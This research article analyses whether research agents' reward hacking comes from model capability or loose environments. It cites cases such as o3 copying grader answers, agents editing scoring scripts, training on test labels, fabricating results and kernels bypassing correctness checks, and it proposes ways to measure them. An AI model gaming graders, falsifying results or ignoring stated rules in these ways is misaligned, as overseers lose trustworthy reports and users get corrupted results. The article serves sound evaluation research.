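# Why research agents circumvent their constraints: separating model capability from loose environments

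## What is circumvention by a research agent, and what are the two explanations of it?

A research agent is a language model with tools that carries out research or machine-learning engineering over many steps. It reads code, trains models and runs experiments, and at the end a program or a second model scores its output. Sometimes an agent gets a high score without doing the research, by rewriting the scoring script, training on the test answers, or making up a measurement. Researchers call this reward hacking, cheating or gaming. Circumvention covers all of these and means gaining score or progress in a way that the task's evident intent or stated rules exclude.

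The capability explanation attributes circumvention to the model, because an agent that is good at searching for ways to get a high score will also find forbidden ones. The looseness explanation attributes it to the task, whose designer left open a shortcut that a competent designer would have closed. Both could be true at once, and much of the difficulty is finding out how much each contributes.

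### One run, step by step

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark small enough to show a whole run. One of its tasks uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that a model must sort into ten classes. The agent starts with an instruction to improve the test score and a fresh workspace folder containing the data, a training script, a scoring script and a reference version of the metric. The data is split into a training set, a validation set for checking choices along the way, and a held-out test set that determines the final score. The agent proposes edits to the files, and the software around it applies them, runs the training and scoring scripts, and records the resulting accuracy. An honest agent might change the learning rate or the shape of the network, and the accuracy would go up because the model had become better at classifying photographs.

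Most research agents work through a command line instead, and for much longer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assembled 169 runs on 13 machine-learning research tasks; the median run had 264 commands and a transcript of over a million characters. The paper writes a run's trajectory as a sequence τ = (s₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_T, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state and each step adds the agent's private reasoning r, a command a and the terminal's output o. The score is R = V(env_T), where V is the grader and env_T is the final state of the workspace. Because the score is computed only from that final state, an agent can reach the same R with a better model or with a trick. Li and colleagues therefore argue that only the trajectory can show whether an agent hacked.

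An agent could circumvent the CIFAR-10 task by editing the scoring script in its folder. A one-line patch could make the script print 99% regardless of how the model performs. Li and colleagues list a subtler edit, in which the agent makes the script report the score from the best random seed instead of the mean over seeds. Atinafu and Cohen detect tampering by checking whether the script has changed and by comparing the reported accuracy with the accuracy they recompute using untouched code.

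An agent can also raise its reported accuracy by reading the held-out answers. The training script opens the test files and trains the model on their labels. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent adds the test set to the training data and repeats it up to ten times. The scoring script stays intact, so the reported and recomputed accuracy can both be high, and comparing them doesn't reveal the circumvention. Atinafu and Cohen therefore rely on a log of the files that the training script opens.

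The agent can also fabricate a required result. If the task also required the accuracies of five separate training runs, an agent could train once and make up the other four numbers. Li and colleagues describe fake result files showing a perfect score on a retrieval task.

Their taxonomy has eight categories, and some of the hacks don't touch the grader or the test data. In one example, an agent asked to speed up language model serving answers the benchmark's requests with dummy tokens, which raises the measured throughput from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. The training data can also contain a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a prediction task in which each target is y = βᵀx + b_e + noise. A model can learn the βᵀx term from the features x, while b_e is an offset specific to the entity e, the person or device that the sample came from. The same entities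 appear in the training set and the public test set, so an agent can greatly improve its public score by looking up an entity's average instead of predicting from the features. The gain disappears on a hidden test set with new entities.

Some cases are hard to classify because "evident intent" calls for a judgement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the customer better. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, reports a less clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One of its tasks allows only a few programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left that task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models had learned a trick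 or forgotten the instructions.

### The terms

The environment of a run is everything the agent acts in: files, tools, permissions, instructions and the grader. The grader is the code or model that turns the agent's output into a score. The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes it the results of its tool calls and collects its output. Anthropic notes that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. An exploit is a specific route of circumvention that an environment leaves open, such as a scoring script that the agent can overwrite. Environment looseness means how many exploits there are and how easy they are to find and use. Hardening an environment means removing exploits or making them harder to use. An impossible task is one that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is circumvention.

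On the model's side, capability is how well a model does tasks honestly, measured separately from its circumvention. Search power is how many candidate plans an agent can generate and test, which depends on both the model and its budget. Propensity is how likely a model is to use an exploit once it has found one. Post-training follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from scores. The exploit rate is the share of runs with circumvention, and it can count attempts or successes. The two counts can differ widely. When METR's staff read through the runs of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, they found that many of its attempts had failed.

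### Capability or looseness

According to the capability explanation, agents circumvent constraints because they search for whatever raises their score. They think up plans, try some and keep what works, whether or not the designer intended it. A stronger model thinks of more plans and can carry out more complicated ones. For example, when METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, o3's code searched back through the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timing depended on. A model has to be fairly good at programming to cheat in this way.

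If capability is the cause, stronger models should have a higher exploit rate than weaker ones in the same environment. Exploits should also persist after patching, because an agent that loses one route will look for another.

But greater capability can also make circumvention less likely. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it needs fewer shortcuts, and it better understands what the designer wanted. METR observes that older cases of reward hacking could look like failures of understanding. For example, an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners did not know what the objects in the game stood for. That explanation does not fit o3, which answered "no" all ten times when METR asked, after one of its hacking plans, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention.

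The looseness explanation attributes circumvention to the agent's workspace. Prasad and colleagues name a large action space, a fuzzy objective and broad permissions as the properties that make automated research prone to hacking. A designer can change all three without changing the model. If looseness is the cause, the exploit rate should vary with the environment, be similar for different models in the same environment, and fall to zero when the designer removes the loopholes.

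METR's figures for o3 show that something other than the model affects how often it reward hacks, but they leave open whether that something is a loose environment. Counting failed attempts too, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its broad suite of software tasks, and a rate more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, its suite of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. However, METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that they run in a different harness.

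There is also a case that a loose environment cannot explain. In a METR task about programming contests, the agent often assumed that the answers were accessible and wrote code to read them, although the environment contained none. Closing exploits can prevent circumvention from succeeding, but here the agent attempted it with no exploit available.

### What training has taught the model

METR counted those futile attempts as reward hacking because the model seemed to have learned the behaviour in training. Training is therefore a third factor, separate from the model's capability and the environment under test. A model receives no reward for its score during an evaluation. METR thinks a model that cheats there learned to do so in training, where cheating was rewarded, and still does it in environments that resemble the training ones. Two equally capable models could then differ in their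 propensity to cheat simply because their developers trained them on different tasks, with graders of different quality.

An agent that can find an exploit does not always use it. In 42.9% of the runs that Prasad and colleagues judged, the agents did not hack, and the same agent would take the shortcut in one run and leave it in another of identical structure. Prasad and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is a stochastic tendency, which mitigations could in principle shift. In Atinafu and Cohen's fully open workspace, a scripted attacker tampered with the evaluator and leaked test data in every episode. Two small language models in the same workspace tried to edit the evaluator in half of their episodes but, so far as the file log shows, never opened the held-out data during training, though it was just as accessible. The log does not show whether the models failed to think of opening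 the data or thought of it and declined, and any low exploit rate is ambiguous in this way.

### What turns on the answer

The explanation determines whether patching a benchmark is enough. If looseness explains most cases, the people who maintain a benchmark can repair it and trust the scores afterwards. If capability does, each repair works only until an agent finds another way around the constraints. If training does, the training environments need the repair. METR favours repairing them. When a monitor catches a hack during training, it says, the developer should patch the scoring function instead of punishing the model, since punishment also rewards hacks too subtle for the monitor to catch. A loose environment can also make the next model more prone to circumvention. Li and colleagues point out that the graders of research tasks double as reward signals for reinforcement learning, so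 a hack that a grader misses corrupts the training signal.

The answer also determines whether a measurement applies to later models. If loose environments fully explain circumvention, an exploit rate of zero on a hardened benchmark should hold for next year's model. If the model's search power also matters, the result holds for the models tested and perhaps few others.

An older argument holds that powerful planning tends to route around constraints, though cases of circumvention may or may not bear on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, set it out in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. An AI with preferences U_i settles on a best plan X_i that its makers dislike, so they add a penalty P_i to rule it out. The AI behaves acceptably for a while. Then it grows more capable, gains new options, and settles on a plan X_{i+1} that is very similar to X_i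 but altered just enough to escape the penalty. In his example, the programmers forbid an AI that maximises human happiness from administering heroin. It switches to cocaine and, some patches later, to paying humans to administer the heroin. Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. The AI must choose plans by their consequences, or run some other search that can find a plan close to the blocked one. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the nearby plans, unlike tic-tac-toe, where no other square can substitute for the centre. And the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value in that domain. In a 2021 written dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave a related reason, which is that a system that has become very good at driving red cars can also drive blue ones, whether its makers wanted that or not.

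A reader named Paul gave the first reply in the comments under the Arbital article. He accepted the reasoning but thought sensible people would build a different kind of system, because one that maximises some explicit quantity minus a list of ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed" to him for many reasons. Yudkowsky answered that the real disagreement was probably about whether advanced agents will take the maximum of anything over a rich space, and that he expected they would. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected on different grounds in the 2021 dialogue, saying that people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith puts his hope in motivations that apply directly to actions, so that an AI rejects a rogue option because it is rogue, whatever the outcome would be.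 He grants that an AI that also has long-term goals might still find the nearest unblocked strategy that its scruples allow.

Research agents are an awkward test of these arguments. People now routinely instruct them to make one number go up, subject to a few prohibitions, which is close to the design that Paul thought nobody sensible would pursue. But the instruction is only text that the model reads, and a model can follow it without being a maximiser of anything. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI behaves well after each patch until it becomes more capable, so a patch that stops one model is no evidence against his view. An agent taking an unguarded shortcut is weak evidence for it, since an agent with very little search power could do the same. Stronger evidence would be an agent that finds a neighbouring route when one is blocked, and does so more often as models get stronger.

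## When can the two causes be told apart at all?

Every successful circumvention requires both a loophole in the environment and a model that finds and uses it. Whether it is possible to tell how much each cause contributed depends on how the two combine.

### Open, found and used

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which o3 had to extract certain request identifiers from a 50-megabyte service log, a task that takes an honest agent about eight tool calls. When o3 listed the contents of its task folder, it saw an index file that the instructions had not mentioned. The file belonged to the grader and already contained the right identifiers, so o3 copied them into its answer in two calls.

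For this to happen, the exploit had to be open, meaning that the grader's file had to be readable. The agent had to find the file, and then it had to use it instead of working through the log anyway. For a single exploit j, the chance that a run ends in circumvention is roughly

p_j = o_j × f_j × u_j

where o_j is the chance that exploit j is open in the task at hand, f_j is the chance that the agent finds it if it is open, and u_j is the chance that the agent uses it once found. (For simplicity, every use of an open exploit counts as a success.) With several exploits, the total chance is roughly the sum of the p_j. The sum comes out slightly too high, because one run can use two exploits. Ten independent exploits with a 2% chance each add up to 20%, but the chance that a run uses at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

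The environment's designer controls o, for example through file permissions. The chance that the model finds an exploit depends on its capability and budget, and on how well the environment hides the exploit. The chance that the model then uses the exploit depends on its training, its instructions, and how hard the task is for that model to do honestly. So the environment affects all three terms, and capability affects at least two.

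Because the terms multiply, the effect of one depends on the size of the others. Suppose a weak model finds an exploit 20% of the time, a strong model finds it 60% of the time, and both use it in half of the runs in which they find it. If the exploit is open in every task, the exploit rate is 10% for the weak model and 30% for the strong one. If it is open in one task in ten, the rates are 1% and 3%. The gap between the same two models shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, and it disappears if the exploit is never open.

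### A worked example

The next table uses the same invented numbers, except that the strong model now circumvents its constraints in 4% of hardened-environment runs instead of 3%. The extra percentage point could come from runs in which the model finds its usual route closed and then discovers another.

| Environment | Weak model | Strong model | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
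| Loose | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Gap between environments | 9 points | 26 points | |

The strong model in the loose environment has an exploit rate 29 points higher than the weak model in the hardened one. Capability's share of that gap depends on which change comes first. Starting from the weak model in the hardened environment, switching to the strong model adds 3 points, and then loosening the environment adds 26. Loosening the environment first adds 9 points, and then switching models adds 20. Capability therefore accounts for 10% of the gap in one order and 69% in the other, even though the four rates are the same.

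The two answers differ because the causes interact. Changing only the model adds 3 points and changing only the environment adds 9, for a total of 12, but changing both adds 29. The other 17 points appear only when a strong model runs in a loose environment, and the table gives no basis for attributing them to either cause.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they ask how much of a disease a risk factor accounts for. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a case in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. Dust is therefore assigned 10.0% if smoking comes first in the calculation, but it would generally be assigned a different figure if it came first.

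The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Statisticians often analyse rates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In log-odds, the rates of 1%, 4%, 10% and 30% become −4.60, −3.18, −2.20 and −0.85. The gap between the models is about 1.42 in the hardened environment and 1.35 in the loose one, so the interaction almost vanishes. Capability accounts for 36% to 38% of the total gap, whichever change comes first.

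The right scale depends on the question, so a claim that capability and looseness "do not interact" means little unless it names the scale. Someone who wants to know how many results will be corrupt needs percentage points, since the stronger model adds 30 circumventions per thousand runs in the hardened environment and 200 in the loose one. Log-odds may be better for predicting the rate in a new environment. If the weak model's rate there were 3%, adding a gap of about 1.38 would predict 11% for the strong model, provided the gap stays as steady as it was in the first two environments. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) develops tests of whether an interaction differs from zero and also discusses versions for log-risk and log-odds.

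If greater capability lowers the circumvention rate in one environment and raises it in another, no rescaling that keeps the rates in order can remove the interaction. Suppose the strong model had a rate of 0.5% in the hardened environment, below the weak model's 1%, because it could do the task honestly, but still had a rate of 30% in the loose environment, above the weak model's rate there. This result would rule out any general claim that capability increases circumvention.

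### Why a share has no unique value

Geneticists had this argument decades ago, about how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, distinguished two tasks that people tend to confuse. One is finding which of two alternative causes produced a case, such as whether an agent forgot a rule or ignored it, which is sometimes possible. The other is dividing up a result that several causes produced together. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

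*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, reprinted from 1988) starts from a case in which it makes sense to ask which cause contributed more. A physicist can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because separate laws give the two forces, which can be calculated independently and then added. Exploit rates are different, because no law gives the number of circumventions that a model or an environment would produce without the other.

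The usual way around the problem is to divide up the variation instead of the result. An analysis of variance calculates how much of the variation across a collection of cases is associated with differences in each cause, and how much with their interaction. Lewontin objected that the answer is local, because it depends on which cases are in the collection. The invented table shows how much the answer can change. With equal numbers of weak and strong models, and of hardened and loose tasks, capability accounts for 26% of the variance in the expected rates, looseness for 60% and the interaction for 14%. With the same four rates, capability's share falls to 14% if nine in ten tasks are hardened and rises to 71% if nine in ten are loose.

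When a leaderboard runs many models in a single environment, all the differences in expected exploit rate come from the models, because nothing else varies. The environment could still matter, since hardening it might bring every model's rate to zero. Lewontin made the same point about genetics. A trait can have a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all of its variation in a population, and a simple change of environment could still alter it completely.

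Economists often deal with the dependence on order by averaging over all the orders. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which calculates how much the outcome changes when each cause is added, in every possible order, and takes the mean for that cause. In the invented example, capability gets (3 + 20)/2 = 11.5 points and looseness gets (9 + 26)/2 = 17.5. These add up to 29, so capability's share is about 40%.

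The method has a mathematical justification. Audoly and colleagues state that it is the only one with four properties: the contributions add up to the whole, the order makes no difference, a cause that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions are linear in the outcome. But these properties divide the interaction by convention. In one example from Audoly and colleagues, the outcome includes a term β₃X₂X₃, which vanishes if either X₂ or X₃ is absent, and each input gets half of it. Capability and looseness likewise get 8.5 of the 17 interaction points each. The equal split follows from the symmetry requirement and would be the same whatever agents and graders were like. No single change in the table moves the exploit rate by 11.5 points.

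The averaged share is therefore a poor guide to what an intervention would do. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* applies the method to a simulated chain of eleven barriers that a person must pass to get recourse against an algorithm. The chances of passing them multiply, as do the chances that an exploit is open, found and used. The paper presents its averaged shares as an allocation under the model and "not as a causal claim". The shares are fairly even, with no barrier above 11%, yet removing a single barrier achieves almost nothing while the others remain. In circumvention, the designer wants the chain to fail. The agent succeeds only if every chance is high, so reducing any one of them to zero stops the exploit, whatever share that chance has.

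Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proposes reporting the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the two causes. For the invented table, that gives 3 points for changing only the model, 9 for changing only the environment and 17 for the interaction. These three figures are more informative than a pair of shares, but the 3 and the 9 apply only when starting from the weak model in the hardened environment. Starting from the strong model in the loose environment, swapping in the weak model removes 20 points and hardening the environment removes 26. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate the changes from any starting point.

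Practical decisions often fix the starting point, so a laboratory can forecast a stronger model's effect without settling capability's "true" share. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* notes that a figure for one particular order may be useful when health authorities introduce interventions one after another. Similarly, a laboratory about to run a stronger model in its existing loose environment should expect a rise of 20 points, but if it hardens the environment first, it should expect the new model to add 3.

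*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends talk of more and less important causes, with everyday examples such as which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. In the invented table, looseness has the larger effect whether we compare the causes when each changes first (9 points against 3) or when each changes last (26 against 20), so it is reasonable to call it the bigger cause here. But the ranking holds only for these two models and these two environments. It could reverse if the weak model were weaker or the loose environment less loose.

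Lewontin's argument has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology accept that heritability figures are misleading about the causes of human traits, but Sesardic strongly defends the figures, and Pearson and Tal defend them more cautiously. Part of the dispute is empirical, since the figures are much less misleading if the interactions are small. Lewontin granted that an analysis of variance does describe causes when their effects simply add. But we have good reason to expect large interactions in exploit rates measured in percentage points, because the environment must leave an exploit open and the agent must find it.

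Instead, Lewontin wanted the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Critics reply that nobody can produce such a table for complex human traits, and he agreed, because researchers cannot test the same human genotype in a variety of environments. This obstacle is much smaller for language models, because a researcher can run the same model thousands of times each in a hardened and a loose environment, with no memory carried over between runs.

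### Crossing models with environments

The share of circumvention due to capability has no unique value, but an experimenter can measure, for each environment, what would change if only the model changed. This requires running every model in every version of the environment, with the same tasks, harness and budget, and reporting the rate for each combination. Thaman comes close to this design, with 13 models and both a baseline and a hardened environment, but reports the effect of hardening only as an average over the models. An average cannot show whether hardening narrows the difference in rates between strong and weak models.

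The experimenter should also log attempted exploits, whether or not they succeed. In a hardened environment, exploits may succeed less often because the agent no longer tries them or because it tries and fails, and the experimenter needs the log to tell which. A count of successes would miss the METR agents that searched for answers in an environment containing none. A correct answer can also come from an exploit. Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately, so the run in which o3 copied the grader's identifiers counts as both.

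Logging attempts is difficult because hardening the environment can remove the evidence. If the designer deletes the grader's file, an agent that would have copied it leaves no trace. The designer could catch the attempt by leaving the file visible, blocking access to it and logging every request. But the agent would then learn that the file is off limits, which may deter it from trying anything else.

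A few additional runs can help separate the three terms of the model. A script that always carries out a known exploit, like the attacker in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, tests whether the exploit is open. If the agent is told where the exploit is, its chance of finding it is close to one, so the exploit rate mostly measures how often it uses an exploit it has found. If the agent is asked to break the grader by any means, it will almost always use an exploit it finds, so the rate mostly measures how often it finds one. Suppose the strong model's 30% in the loose environment came from finding the exploit 60% of the time and using it half of the time. Telling it where the exploit is should then give a rate of about 50%, and asking it to break the grader should give about 60%. These estimates are rough, because an agent may take a hint about an exploit as permission to use it, or as a sign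 that the agent is being tested.

The agent's written reasoning is a less reliable way to distinguish finding an exploit from using it. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of the exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale. In the other 28%, the agent used an exploit without explaining why. So an agent that doesn't circumvent its constraints and never mentions an exploit may still have found one.

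Holding training fixed is the hardest requirement. Developers usually train their stronger models differently from their weaker ones, and this can change whether a model uses an exploit as well as whether it finds one. Thaman compares two DeepSeek models that share a base model but had different post-training. They solved similar shares of the tasks (77.8% and 81.2%), but their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. Anyone who put these two models in the columns of the invented table would mistake a difference in training for a difference in capability.

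One way to avoid this is to give a single model different budgets, which changes its search power but not its training. Another is to compare models of different sizes that went through the same post-training. This comparison is less clean because the larger model may have discovered more exploits during that training, received more reward for them, and so learned different habits.

### How many runs it takes

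Low exploit rates make the crossed design expensive. Suppose that a team wants to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 3%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The number of runs it needs in each cell of the table is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or 764. A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so the team needs about 770 runs per cell and 3,080 for a two-by-two table.

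Thaman puts the cost of an episode on frontier models at $5 to $50, so 3,080 runs would cost between about $15,000 and $154,000. Thaman's benchmark yields about 275 scored observations per model, from 40 six-step task instances scored step by step and 35 chains of one to seven steps, each scored as a whole. That is enough to distinguish DeepSeek's 0.6% exploit rate from 13.9%, but not to establish that a rate is zero. For the two models with no recorded exploits, the 95% confidence interval extends to as much as 1.3%.

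Testing for an interaction usually takes many more runs, because it compares two gaps and so includes the noise from all four cells. Suppose the stronger model raises the rate from 1% to 3% in a hardened environment and from 10% to 14% in a loose one. Detecting the 2-point difference between those gaps takes about 4,900 runs per cell. A very large interaction is easier to detect. The 17-point interaction in the earlier invented example would take only about 95 runs per cell.

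Even 770 runs per cell would give only an imprecise estimate of the interaction in log-odds. For the invented rates, the 95% interval would extend about 0.84 on each side of the estimate. The test might well miss an interaction in which the stronger model multiplies the odds of circumvention by twice as much in one environment as in the other. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* recommends a simpler analysis when the test finds no significant interaction, but with rates this low, a non-significant result is weak grounds for leaving the interaction out.

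All these figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task are correlated. If a task has an obvious exploit, most of its runs may end in circumvention, and the hundredth run adds little information beyond the first ten. A team should therefore spread its runs over many tasks, and use the same tasks in every cell so that differences between tasks largely cancel out.

Counting attempts, not just successes, can reduce the number of runs needed, since attempts are at least as common as successes and sometimes far more common. Detecting a threefold difference takes only about 60 runs per cell when the rates are 10% and 30%.

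## What do the cases seen in research agents establish?

Most of the well-known cases began when an agent produced an implausible score or did something odd, rather than as planned experiments. Somebody investigated, and the developers repaired the environment. A repair could serve as a rough experiment if the model stayed the same and somebody counted circumventions before and after. That has rarely happened, so readers have to look for other evidence in the cases.

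### Two systems from Sakana AI

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system that takes an existing codebase, thinks up research ideas, edits the code, runs experiments and writes a paper, for about $15 per paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* lists some of the system's mishaps as "bloopers". In one run, the system edited its code to launch itself, and the script kept calling itself endlessly. In another, its experiments hit a time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code run faster.

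The weakness was that the agent could rewrite and launch the script that ran its own experiments. Sakana AI recommended running the system in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, but published no count of such edits before or after a fix. Neither run was clearly circumvention. The self-launching script gained the agent nothing and looks like a mistake. The account includes no rule against changing the time limit, and a human programmer whose script timed out might well raise it too. Still, the case shows that an agent needs little capability to get around a constraint when the constraint is a line of code it can edit.

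Sakana's second system, the AI CUDA Engineer, is a clearer case. It writes kernels, small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. A language model translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's language for its processors. An evolutionary search then produces variants of the kernel and keeps the fast ones that pass a correctness check. In February 2025, Sakana claimed that the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch.

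By then Sakana had already caught the system cheating once. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that the company threw out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Sakana missed a second exploit, which Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, credits a Twitter user with finding in some of the published kernels. These kernels exploited the evaluation code's handling of memory, which in a number of cases let them skip the correctness check. Sakana apologised, said it had made the evaluation harness more robust, and admitted that the system could also find exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

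Those tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 operations and small networks. In Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the system on 200 of them and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding error could hide a wrong answer. In others, the output hardly changed with the random seed, so a kernel could pass without using its input. Kernels that exploited such flaws passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

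Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel from several starting states and on several input configurations, and times it in more than one way. The best speedups on this benchmark were about 2.5 times. On two of the simpler operations, the optimised kernels still lost performance on input shapes that the search had not used. That may be ordinary over-tuning, since a kernel that is fast for only one shape is good engineering if the user needs only that shape.

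The record doesn't show that closing one route caused the system to look for another, although a new exploit turned up after each repair, as in Yudkowsky's story of the nearest unblocked strategy. The system could have been using the memory exploit and the task exploits all along, with people discovering them one at a time. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 comes from dropping tasks, and nobody has reported running the same system before and after a patch. The models also changed. According to Import AI, the February system used models such as DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, while the follow-up used o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

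Evolutionary search can also make a rare exploit common. If each kernel that a model proposes has a 1% chance of containing an exploit, a search through 100 independent proposals has a 63% chance of producing at least one. A kernel with a fake 50-fold speedup outranks every legitimate one, so the search keeps it. In the version Lange and colleagues describe, the harness also shows the model up to five earlier kernels that passed the checks, sorted from slowest to fastest, as examples to improve on. The model may therefore build the next generation of kernels on an exploit that arose by accident. Because the search power comes largely from the harness, a high rate of fake kernels at the end is weak evidence of how inclined the model was to cheat on any one attempt.

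Repairing the grader also leaves the old results in circulation. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, a reviewing program examined the fastest supposedly correct kernel in the archive. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, the program rejected it and examined the next fastest.

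### One model on two sets of tasks

METR's 2025 report on o3 comes closer to an experiment, because the model is the same and the tasks differ. o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which works out to about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, counting failed attempts. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

In that task, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting weights almost the same as a reference model's. The score depends on how long the script takes. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer who repeated the test points out the obvious exploit of copying the reference weights and skipping the training.

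METR gives three possible reasons for the gap between the suites, and they affect different steps between an exploit being available and an agent using it. The visible scoring function could affect both whether agents find an exploit and whether they use it, harder tasks could make solving the task honestly less attractive, and the different harness could affect either finding or use. The suites differ in all three ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate the effects.

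The suites also differ in how they score tasks and how METR looked for hacks. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, and no score can exceed 1, so an agent that has solved the task honestly gains nothing by cheating. But on the fine-tuning task, an agent can always improve its score by cutting more seconds. On RE-Bench, METR staff inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three task families where those inspections had found hacking. On HCAST, a second model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) flagged suspicious runs for staff to review.

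Different detection methods probably explain only a small part of the gap. METR tried both methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitoring model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. If the monitoring model had missed half of o3's hacks on HCAST, the true ratio would still be more than 21. It would have to have missed about 42 of every 43 hacks to account for the whole gap.

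The differences within RE-Bench are as striking as the difference between the suites. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page. If o3's runs were spread evenly over them, the fine-tuning task alone would contribute 14 percentage points, or nearly half of the overall rate. METR describes the scoring function as visible on RE-Bench generally, but it found hacks among the high-scoring runs in only three task families. So a visible scoring function does not reliably lead to successful hacking. The tasks probably also differ in how easily an agent can fake a good score. However, METR did not read all of the runs on the other tasks, so it could have missed failed attempts there.

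METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores. It knows of only one case in which a person cheated in the way the models do. These people had access to many of the same loopholes and were presumably skilled enough to find some of them. If so, neither a loose environment nor the ability to find an exploit is enough to produce circumvention, and the models differ from people in their willingness to use the exploit. METR cautions that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which they occasionally did.

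Changing the instructions tests willingness more directly, because the model and the available exploit stay the same. METR added four different instructions to the fine-tuning task, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to hack. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs.

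The software engineer's replication had a different result. With the original prompt, o3 hacked in all ten runs. Adding a sentence that said it could not just copy the reference model had no effect. When the prompt instead warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 hacked in three runs out of ten. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.003). The hacking returned with a further prompt that was written to sound like a colleague's request and didn't mention disqualification. But the warning was one of several prompts the engineer tried, and the only judge was a language model that the engineer had checked on a few examples. If the warning's effect is real, o3 may have responded to the threat of losing its score after ignoring plain statements of what the user wanted.

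### Benchmarks that audit their runs

Newer research benchmarks check every run for circumvention, not only runs with strange scores. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five recent conference papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. The agents can call the grader at any time. After each run, a second agent inspects the logs, the history of saved changes and the edited files for signs such as altered evaluation code or suspiciously perfect results. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this inspector by planting known hacks and refining its instructions. This shows that the inspector can catch the kinds of hack its designers thought of, but not how well it handles others.

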